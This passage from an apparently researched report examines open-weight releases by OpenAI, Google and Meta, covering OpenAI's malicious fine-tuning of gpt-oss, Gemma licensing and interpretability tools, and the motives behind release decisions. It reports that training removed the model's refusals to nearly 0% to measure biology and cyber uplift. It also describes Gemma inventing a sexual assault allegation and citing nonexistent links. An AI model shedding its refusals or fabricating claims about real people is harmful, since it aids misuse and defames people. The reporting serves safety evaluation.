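OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's internal training methods on a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b. They first trained it to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. They then tried to raise its capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. They skipped AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's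 framework, because they judged the model far from the framework's High level and unlikely to reach it through fine-tuning.

A model is rated High in biology if it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testing that directly would be enormously risky, so the group used question sets on skills such a project would require. They compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

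| Biology test | Skill tested | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
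| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, from unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The Gryphon result is the best argument for testing a model after hostile training. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it beat the human expert score of about 20%. A developer who had tested only the released model would have concluded that it was harmless on those questions. On ProtocolQA, the altered model stayed below the expert benchmark of 54%, even though the group had built extra training data for that skill.

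SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results are slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's internal ones, in which gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, and they deserve some extra weight because an outside group took part.

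The hostile training improved the model much less in cybersecurity. The group used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the altered model improved slightly, possibly by chance, and still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. They also tested models on five simulated networks, which require chaining many steps together. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints.

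Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to better web browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the original gpt-oss never refused those tasks and browsing was rarely useful. The model mostly failed them for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

The group concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI says the findings informed its decision to release the weights. They are good evidence that gpt-oss did not greatly increase danger by the standards of mid-2025, but weaker evidence about the High threshold itself, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that o3 fell below it, and then used o3 to judge gpt-oss.

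The study is also relevant to whether developers can make open models safer by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous documents and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may gain little by putting the biology data back, but they acknowledge as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable. Halving a dataset is a mild measure, so its failure is weak evidence about stricter filtering.

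### Reviewers and objections

According to OpenAI, three independent expert groups reviewed the method and recommended improvements to the training and evaluations. OpenAI described the recommendations in the model card and adopted many of them, though evidently not all. Wallace and colleagues thank the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio, and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems) for feedback. SecureBio also helped produce some of the results.

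The comparison with other open models was uneven, because Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the hostile training. They admit this but say that most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was, so the unevenness can't account for the finding that it added little risk.

Wallace and colleagues may also not have brought out everything gpt-oss could do, and this objection is harder to answer. They acknowledge that their training data were limited, with no examples of newly discovered real-world software flaws, and that they gave the model only simple tools. An attacker could do better, and could also wait. The weights released in August 2025 will still be available in 2028, when people will have better training methods and much stronger models to generate training data. Measuring what a capable attacker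 could do in mid-2025 might be enough for a closed model, because the developer can test again and change the service, but OpenAI can't change copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

The group also recognises a weakness in comparing each release with existing open models. If every developer shows that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one someone else published, every release passes, and the public eventually has models at the High level even though no single developer took a large step. The group therefore recommends that developers also consider the absolute level of danger.

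Another worry is that the paper could serve as instructions for attackers. Wallace and colleagues answer that they described their procedure only in outline and did not publish the altered weights. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from examining the models behind the results. To check the results, a research group would need to repeat the training, and few have a budget in the millions.

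OpenAI invited outsiders to look for problems in the released models through a red-teaming contest, in which people try to make a model misbehave. It offered a $500,000 prize fund and promised to publish a report and a set of test questions based on the findings.

### What has OpenAI released since?

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content, in the same two sizes and under the same licence as gpt-oss. A developer writes a policy, and the model takes the policy and a message as input, reasons about whether the message breaks the policy, and gives a verdict. This is useful to people who study moderation, because they can change the policy without retraining the model. But OpenAI made both models by fine-tuning gpt-oss, so the release gave researchers no newer general model to study.

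OpenAI had not released a general-purpose open-weight successor to gpt-oss by 4 December 2026, sixteen months after gpt-oss came out. OpenAI's index of releases lists nine entries between 9 July and 4 November 2026, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and none is an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* adds GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, but no open-weight model. On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol through ChatGPT and its API, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

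There is less evidence for the first half of 2026. On OpenAI's community forum, a user posted *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, asking for a second gpt-oss model, with 48 billion parameters, distilled from GPT-5.5 and trained on web data collected in April 2026. The user probably wouldn't have asked for this if OpenAI had just released something similar, but one forum post can't establish that it hadn't.

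In July 2026, OpenAI also widened access by offering 100,000 academic researchers free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models. The offer saves them money on ordinary research but doesn't include the models' weights.

OpenAI has also supported open weights in public. Microsoft organised a letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argued against government limits on such models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories and lists OpenAI as a later addition. However, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Even if that report is wrong, OpenAI's signature isn't a sign that gpt-oss will have a successor, because a company can defend everyone's right to publish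 weights without publishing any of its own.

### Could a newer model pass the same test?

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical, for capabilities that could open up new routes to severe harm. High models need safeguards before OpenAI deploys them, and Critical models need them during development as well. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests. As with Muse Spark, people who downloaded the weights could leave those protections off.

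The argument for releasing gpt-oss was that even after malicious fine-tuning, its capabilities stayed around or below those of o3, which was below the High threshold. GPT-6.2 Sol has already passed that threshold without such training. If its weights were released, an attacker could train away its refusals and keep its abilities, much as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, so testing it with malicious fine-tuning could only measure how far above the threshold it can go.

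OpenAI could instead argue that other open models are already as dangerous, so one more adds little risk. That was untrue for cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. The Decoder reported in its coverage of the letter that even recent open models such as China's Kimi K3 were far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity benchmarks. The argument will become easier to make if open models catch up, but the group's own warning about a series of small steps would then apply.

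Hacking may also be the hardest dangerous ability to remove from a model before release. A developer can try to delete documents about dangerous biological viruses from the training data without much effect on the rest of the model, but it can't easily remove the ability to plan, use a terminal and recover from mistakes without ruining the model's ability to program. The altered gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it was bad at long tasks in general, and developers have since worked to make models better at long tasks because customers pay for that.

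OpenAI's most obvious option is to release a weaker model. The test would allow a new open model that stays below High after hostile training, and such a model could still be better than gpt-oss for studying chains of thought or building model organisms. But it would have to be much weaker than the cheaper models OpenAI sells now. InfoCity reports that Sol trails Astra by less than half a percent on one programming test at about a fifth of the cost, and Sol is rated Critical too. A small model distilled from one of these might still be capable enough to fail the test, so OpenAI would have to test it rather than assume it is safe because it is small.

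Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High capability threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. They said developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks. They also called for investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

OpenAI has not suggested in its more recent statements that it intends to relax its thresholds. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability, with the first check focusing on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal is about progress towards superintelligence rather than open weights, but an open release would fit badly with it because OpenAI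 cannot monitor a copy on somebody else's computer.

OpenAI set these limits itself and could revise them or decide that a new safeguard is strong enough. Until then, researchers can expect any open model from OpenAI to lack the hacking ability that earned its closed models their Critical rating, and they will have to study that ability through a service or with OpenAI's permission.

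## How steady has Google's Gemma line been?

Google has published the weights of every main Gemma generation since it started the family in February 2024. It can do so without giving away its best models, because those belong to a separate, closed family, Gemini. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under a less restrictive licence than any earlier Gemma, six days before Meta introduced the closed model Muse Spark.

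| Generation | Release | Time since the last | Largest model | Licence | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 21 February 2024 | – | 7 billion parameters | Google's own terms | Guidance on responsible use |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | About 4 months | 27 billion | Google's own terms | Gemma Scope |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | About 9 months | 27 billion | Google's own terms | ShieldGemma 2, which checks images for harmful content; later Gemma Scope 2 |
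| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | Nearly 13 months | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | Compressed versions; small helper models that speed up replies |

The gap between Gemma generations has grown each time, according to the dates in the encyclopedia article *Gemma (language model)*. In August 2026, Google DeepMind still listed no generation after Gemma 4. Between generations, Google has released variants for particular jobs, such as translation and medicine, and sometimes a new size. For example, Lacombe and Martins (2026) announced a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, two months after the main Gemma 4 release.

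Longer intervals between releases are not necessarily bad for safety research, since a probe or a model organism stays current for longer. But the model also becomes dated, and Gemma 4's main training data already ended in January 2025, fifteen months before the release, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

Google has also been consistent about base models. The Gemma 4 technical report explains how to fine-tune both the base and finished versions, whereas OpenAI and Meta released only the finished versions of gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open. But Google describes the training data only in general terms, so Gemma is not fully open.

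### From Google's terms to Apache 2.0

Google released the first three generations under a contract, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still applies to them. It lets Google restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that Google reasonably believes breaks the rules. Google can easily do that on its own servers, but it is less clear how it would restrict a copy on a researcher's own computer.

The termination clause is a bigger worry for researchers. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and every "model derivative". Derivatives include fine-tuned versions, so a research group could in principle lose a whole set of model organisms along with the original. They also include models trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma (distillation), although Google claims no rights in the outputs themselves.

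Anyone who shares a Gemma derivative must pass on a copy of the terms, mark the files they changed and bind the next user to Google's restrictions on use. Those restrictions include the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which Google may update. Among other things, it forbids using Gemma to carry out or assist dangerous or illegal activities. The policy is as awkward for safety researchers who train models to misbehave as Meta's acceptable use policies are.

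One argument for terms like these is that a contract is almost the only control a developer has over how people use the weights after release. But contracts restrain users who care about them, such as universities and companies, more than people who want to cause harm.

Google gave up that control when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has no acceptable-use policy and grants an irrevocable copyright licence. People who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep existing notices and say which files they changed, but they needn't restrict what anyone else does with it. Sheshadri and colleagues published altered copies of Llama for AuditBench. A group could do the same with Gemma 4 without first deciding whether a hidden flaw breaches a use policy, though it would still have to follow the law.

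Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the licence change as giving developers clarity, so that they need not "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, called it "a huge milestone", according to The Next Web (2026). Gemma had more than 400 million downloads when Google announced the change, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, celebrated the billionth less than five months later. The new licence may have contributed to this growth, but a much better model may have too.

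Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence covers its weights, but not earlier Gemma models or Google's hosted version. Google revised its old terms on 1 April 2026, the day before it released Gemma 4, and kept them in force for the earlier models. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what the rules allowed and was told that anyone using Gemma 4 through AI Studio's API must follow Google's API terms and a prohibited use policy, so a researcher who wants the freedom of Apache 2.0 has to download the model.

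### A limit of about 30 billion parameters

Google nearly quadrupled the size of its largest Gemma model between the first and second generations, but Gemma 4's largest model has only 15% more parameters than Gemma 2's. Meanwhile, Meta has gone from 405 billion parameters to 816 billion, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published a model with 1.6 trillion.

Google explains the size limit by the hardware people have. Its *Gemma 4* describes models sized to run and be fine-tuned on anything from phones to workstations. At two bytes per parameter, the 31-billion-parameter model needs about 64 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single high-end chip. Google's compressed version needs about 19 gigabytes. Retraining every parameter takes more memory. Solaiman and colleagues' figure for Llama 3.1 405B works out to about eight bytes per parameter, and at that rate Gemma 4 31B would need roughly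 250 gigabytes, or four such chips. Many university groups can manage that, but very few could retrain Muse Spark Open.

The 31-billion-parameter model is also dense, so it uses all its parameters for every word. Researchers studying its internals don't have to work out which experts handled which piece of text, as they do with gpt-oss and the other large open models. Gemma 4 does include one mixture-of-experts model, with 26 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active.

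Gemma 4 31B fits on one chip and performs better than one might expect for its size. On Arena, a website where people compare two replies without knowing which models wrote them, it had a rating of 1451 on 19 June 2026, while Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model, had 1508. On the usual scale, a model that trails by *D* points wins a share of 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) of its comparisons, so people would prefer Gemma's reply about 42% of the time. However, Arena measures which reply people like, and most of its users don't ask for days of difficult work.

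At launch, Google listed the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model third among open models on Arena. Eleven weeks later it was eighth in the technical report's list, behind seven models with at least 744 billion parameters each. It fell because other developers had released better models, while its own rating had barely changed from the 1452 reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*.

For safety research, a more important change is that Gemma can now act as a competent agent. Researchers studying how agents misbehave need one that can do its assigned tasks. Gemma 3 27B completed 6.6% of customer service tasks in a simulated shop, while Gemma 4 31B completed 86.4%. On a hard set of command-line tasks, the score rose from 4% to 36%.

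Gemma 4 can also write out its reasoning before it answers, in a separate mode that earlier generations were not trained to use. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Google does not say in its technical report that it left this reasoning unsupervised, so anyone studying whether the reasoning is honest has to consider that training may have made it look better.

The report also gives little detail on misuse. Google tested Gemma 4 without external safety filters and found few violations of its content policies. That was the right way to test a model that people will run at home. But the report doesn't describe any test after malicious fine-tuning like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

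### Has the gap with Gemini widened?

Google says it built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, but the Gemma 4 technical report contains no Gemini scores. Readers can roughly compare the two families on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, because Google has published results for both.

| Date | Largest Gemma | Gemini model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
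| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B, 42.4% | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 64.7% | 22.3 points |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, 84.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 91.9% | 7.6 points |

On these figures the gap has narrowed by about two-thirds, but the choice of dates favors Gemma 4. Engadget's *Google releases Gemma 4, a family of open models* notes that Gemini 3 Pro came out at the end of 2025, and by April 2026 Google had already followed it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The March 2025 gap depends just as much on timing. Less than two weeks after Gemma 3, Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering and scored 84.0%, nearly 42 points more than Gemma 3.

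Gemma 4 31B almost exactly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's score a year later. So on this test, Google's open models were about a year behind its closed ones, roughly the upper end of the lag that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for open models in general.

GPQA Diamond is also a poor test of the best models because they have little room left to improve on it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of specialist questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 19.5% without web search, while Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The difference is still large on this test, where a small model has less room to store the obscure facts. The evidence suggests that the gap on reasoning questions is not widening, but it covers little of the long and difficult tasks where dangerous abilities are most likely to appear.

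It is unclear how far findings about Gemma apply to Gemini. The two families share research and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, but Google does not say that any Gemma model shares a base model with any Gemini model. Muse Spark Open does share a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, so there is more reason to expect findings about the first to apply to the second.

### The removal from AI Studio

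Google has visibly withdrawn a Gemma model only once, and it withdrew a service, not the weights. *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation* (Miller, 2025) reports that on 31 October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, said Gemma had made up a sexual assault allegation against her. The model had also supplied links to news articles that didn't exist. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn asked how the company would remove the defamatory material from Gemma and told him to shut the model down until Google could control it.

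Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, its website for trying out models, within about a day. It said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, which it had never intended, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*. Nusca's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) reports that Google described the model as one for developers and researchers. Developers could still reach it through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

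Researchers who used Gemma only through the AI Studio page therefore lost access overnight because of a complaint unrelated to research. Those who used the API kept access only because Google chose to leave it running. Researchers who had downloaded the weights were unaffected, and could still put the senator's question to the same model and look for the cause of the answer.

Blackburn objected to this distinction. In a second letter, quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she correctly pointed out that developers had already built Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications and that removing the model from AI Studio did not stop them. She also argued that Google could have prevented the false answer, because Gemini did not invent an allegation when asked the same question. This argument is weaker,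 since one question is a small sample and Gemini is a much more capable model.

Gemma was back in AI Studio by April 2026, five months after the complaint, when Google released Gemma 4 and offered the two largest models there.

### Gemma Scope

Google has paid for tools to study its models' internals and given them away to outside researchers on a larger scale than Meta or OpenAI. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, about a month after Gemma 2, with more than 400 sparse autoencoders in the main set.

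Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three places in every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. One reads the output of the attention step, which moves information between words. Another reads the output of the next step, which processes each word separately. The third reads the running total to which both steps add their results.

They also replaced the standard ReLU function, which keeps even faint positive responses that probably mean nothing. The usual way to remove these with ReLU is to penalise all responses, which also shrinks the strong ones. Gemma Scope instead uses a version called JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own threshold *θ*, learned in training. A feature's value *z* passes through unchanged if it is above *θ* and otherwise becomes zero.

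Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus *λ* times the number of active features. A larger *λ* gives a shorter, more readable list of features but a less faithful copy of what the model computed. No single value suits every study, so the group published several versions for each place in the model.

Lieberum and colleagues report using more than a fifth as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

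Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 in every size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To build it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, many times more than Gemma 3 contains. The release added transcoders, which imitate what a step in the model does to its input, whereas autoencoders only describe the activations at one point. Researchers can chain transcoders to trace how one feature leads to another. Google DeepMind also paid more attention to the chat versions so that researchers could study refusals and attempts to get around them.

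Studies with the first set have had mixed results. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used it to find features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model recognises a name. When they switched on the "known" feature for a name the model didn't know, the model tended to make up facts instead of declining to answer. This plausibly helps explain invented biographies like the senator's, though nobody has shown that it caused hers. Two of the four researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

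*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Stanford University, was less encouraging. It found that asking Gemma 2 in the prompt to talk about a chosen concept worked better than altering its activations with Gemma Scope's features. Simpler methods also beat the autoencoders at detecting concepts. AuditBench later found sparse autoencoders similarly unhelpful for uncovering hidden behaviours. Wu and colleagues could fairly test this expensive method only because Google had published both the weights and the autoencoders, and a negative result from outsiders is more useful than a developer's own account of how well its tools work.

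Google has released tools for Gemma less steadily than it has released weights. Researchers waited about a month for Gemma Scope after Gemma 2, but nine months for Gemma Scope 2 after Gemma 3. Google released Gemma 4 less than four months later, and neither set of tools works on it. In July 2026, Google's collections on Hugging Face included Gemma Scope 2 but no equivalent for Gemma 4. For now, researchers have to choose between Gemma 4, which has a free licence and much stronger abilities, and an older Gemma with ready-made tools and Google's original terms.

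## Why do companies change their release policies?

Google has published the weights of every main Gemma generation, but OpenAI and Meta have each changed their release policies more than once. Observers have attributed the changes to money, Chinese competition, safety, new managers and the government. Each explanation fits some of the companies' decisions, but the timing of others is evidence against it.

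### A decision that can go either way

A company that publishes a model's weights may gain users, and if enough developers build on the model, its conventions may become a standard. Publishing may also help the company recruit researchers who want others to use their work, and it can win political support. But the company loses revenue from people who would have paid for access, helps its rivals, and takes on legal and safety risks, which it has to estimate by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability.

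Suppose a company values the gains from a release at 100. It expects to lose 60 in revenue and puts the other costs at 30. The release is worth 100 − 60 − 30 = 10, so the company publishes. A year later, a better sales team has raised the revenue it would lose by a fifth, to 72. The same release is now worth 100 − 72 − 30 = −2, so the company keeps the model closed.

The company in this invented example values openness as much as before. Its costs and gains were so close that a rise of more than a sixth in lost revenue would have reversed its decision. A company with gains of 300 would have published in both years. A reversal is therefore weak evidence that a company has abandoned its principles or never held them.

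A company can't recall published weights, so it may also do better to wait. Suppose the other costs in the first year are equally likely to be 10 or 50, which still averages 30. Publishing at once is worth 10 on average. If the company first learns from tests which figure is right, it can publish only when those costs are 10, which makes the release worth 30. Waiting is then worth half of 30, or 15, so it is better than publishing at once if the delay itself costs less than 5.

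Outsiders can't measure any of these quantities, so someone who freely chooses the numbers can use the comparison to justify any decision after the fact. A useful explanation has to account for why a company changed its policy when it did.

### Giving away a complement

A company can profit from giving away a product that raises demand for its main one, just as cheap printers help to sell ink. Economists call such products complements. The chipmaker Nvidia has the clearest reason to give away AI models. Open models create customers for its chips beyond the few leading AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Amazon, which rents out computing power, has now also released its first open-weight model. But the analyst Wei Sun doubts that such models will reliably bring in revenue, according to UA.News' *Amazon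 unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026).

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter (PPC Land, 2026). Patience (2026) argues in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that publishing Muse Glimmer cost Meta almost no revenue because Meta was never going to sell much access to a model of that size. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose more, since they sell access directly. Meta also saves the cost of computing replies that customers generate on their own hardware. But it receives no data from downloaded weights, whereas it offers API customers a discount if they let it train on their prompts.

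However, advertising is only a loose complement to a downloadable model. Patience points out that people aren't using WhatsApp when they download Glimmer from Hugging Face. The economics therefore show that Meta can afford to publish weights more easily than its rivals can, but not that it makes money from it.

This explanation fits the Llama years, Google's practice of giving away Gemma while selling Gemini, and Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. Meta plans to use Wonder in its personal agent, first for subscribers, which could create a new source of revenue, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*. The licence for Muse Spark Open also protects revenue. Financial Express interprets the licence's revenue threshold as a way to stop cloud companies from freely selling access to a model that Meta paid to develop.

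Revenue does not explain why Meta returned to open weights in August 2026. By then Meta had raised the minimum it expected to invest that year to $130 billion, and its free cash flow in the second quarter had fallen 91% from a year earlier, as Patience notes. A company short of cash has more reason to sell its models. Current revenue does not explain Meta's move to closed weights in April either, because Meta offered Muse Spark free in its assistant and had no API on general sale. Meta may have been protecting revenue it hoped to earn later, but an outsider can't easily check that.

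### Chinese open models

Competition from China best explains OpenAI's return to open weights. Soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, and two months later he announced the plan for an open model. But his 2022 email to OpenAI's board shows that he had considered releasing one well before DeepSeek was a threat.

By the summer of 2026 the competition was much stronger. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies that use Chinese models. The report found that in August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. An American model could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb said it also valued the freedom to modify open models, and Anysphere, which makes the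 programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Open-weight models have attractions besides price. In July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack by an OpenAI model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

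OpenRouter's figures may understate the use of open models, since they leave out companies that run the models on their own machines. They may also overstate how much money Chinese developers take from American ones, because a large share of cheap tokens can be a small share of revenue. UA.News reports that the number of paid tokens on the platform rose 44-fold between January and November 2026, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%. Outside OpenRouter, American models still accounted for 81% of the app download market in the third quarter, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

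Competition can make a company more or less likely to publish its weights. If customers can already download a good Chinese model, an American company loses less revenue by publishing its own. But it also gains less, because its model is one of several. In the example above, suppose competition cuts the lost revenue from 72 to 55 and the gains from 100 to 90. The release is now worth 90 − 55 − 30 = 5, so the company resumes publishing. If the gains fell to 80 instead, the release would be worth −5 and the company would not publish.

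Chinese competition does not easily explain Meta's closure in April, since DeepSeek had shown the strength of Chinese open models 15 months before. It seems to better explain Meta's return to open releases in August, which followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Patience thinks Meta was responding to something, because it launched Muse Spark 1.2 closed and then promised five days later to open it. However, Meta already planned to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source licence when it introduced the model in April, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), so Kimi K3 may only have made the release more urgent. OpenAI also faced competition from Kimi K3 and had not released a successor to gpt-oss by December.

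In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his letter of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that America and its allies should lead in open-source AI. Wang later said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. But Meta also profits if the world builds on its models. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) supported open-source AI but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it designed. Meta would have had a reason to release Muse Spark Open even if its managers didn't care about American leadership, so we can't tell from the release how sincere they were.

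### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

As models become more capable, the expected harm from publishing them rises. A strict safety threshold rules out releasing any model that crosses it, however large the benefit.

This explanation fits the original Muse Spark, which Meta rated as probably high risk before safeguards. It also fits OpenAI's failure to follow up gpt-oss, since its newer models would struggle to pass the same malicious fine-tuning test.

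Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Wang said in October that Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities." A company's strongest model is usually both the most dangerous to publish and the most profitable to sell, so outsiders can't tell which reason counted for more when Meta withholds Muse Wonder.

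Meta's other models provide better evidence, because safety and commercial interest would lead to different release decisions for them. Muse Ember is a small model for repetitive tasks, and it is probably less dangerous than the 816-billion-parameter model that Meta published a few weeks earlier. Meta sells access to Ember by the token, so it probably kept the weights closed for commercial reasons. The original Muse Spark is evidence for the safety explanation, because Meta closed it when the company had little API revenue to protect.

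Meta's release policy for Muse Spark Open, a later version of the same model, is harder to explain by safety concerns. Meta gave this version extra safety training but reported no test of whether that training survives fine-tuning.

Constantin also sees Wang's rule as close to the opposite of Zuckerberg's podcast remark that it was dangerous for rivals to withhold their best models. But in his August letter Zuckerberg warned against laboratories "keeping them for themselves", and Meta does let outsiders pay to use Muse Wonder. Wang's rule and Zuckerberg's remark can both hold if a release means access to a service, though such a release is much less useful to safety researchers.

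Meta has since given its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Patience thinks the arrangement is meant to reassure customers who worry that Meta will change its policy again. It could make releases more predictable. But Zuckerberg acknowledged in the letter that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors' independence will be hard to judge until they refuse something he wants.

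### New leadership

Meta's policy changed shortly after new managers arrived. In June 2025 the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Fortune (2026) places Meta's turn away from open models after this deal. In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) saw this as a possible sign that Meta would publish less.

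Meta then laid off hundreds of people from its research group FAIR, and its chief scientist Yann LeCun, an advocate of open source, was reportedly about to leave, according to Ferra.ru's *ИИ-модели Meta откажутся от открытого исходного кода* (2025). The same short news item, from December 2025, relays press reports that Meta's next model, code-named Avocado and later named Muse Spark, might be closed.

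The order of events is consistent with new managers having caused Meta's policy change, but they arrived because Llama 4 had disappointed people. Meta might have withheld the weights of its next model under any managers, because it had spent billions of dollars and wanted something to sell.

A change of leadership also doesn't explain Meta's return to open weights, because Wang was in charge then too. Zuckerberg has run Meta throughout, and he said in 2024, before hiring Wang, that it might withhold some models. Altman led OpenAI both when it kept its language models closed and when it published gpt-oss. New managers probably matter most when the arguments are about equally strong on both sides, as they were for the company in the example.

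### Support from Washington

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged open-source and open-weight models. It recommended better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, but let developers decide whether to release their models openly. In November 2026 a White House official told Reuters that "strong support" for open-weight models had long been the administration's policy.

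The plan's release doesn't explain the companies' decisions that summer. Zuckerberg announced his more cautious approach about a week after the release. OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks after the release, but Altman had already announced the model in March.

In August 2026, the government gave developers a more specific reason to publish model weights. An executive order that Donald Trump signed in June lets companies voluntarily submit advanced models for testing. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the order gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials told developers that the government would not run these tests on open-weight models, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*.

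Press accounts differ on who benefits from the exemption for open models. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) emphasises Chinese developers, while *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes an exemption for American ones. Both can be right, because Ramkumar reports that the tests cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. But the officials did not publish the framework, and Xinhua adds that the government might still review open models later if their capabilities improve sharply.

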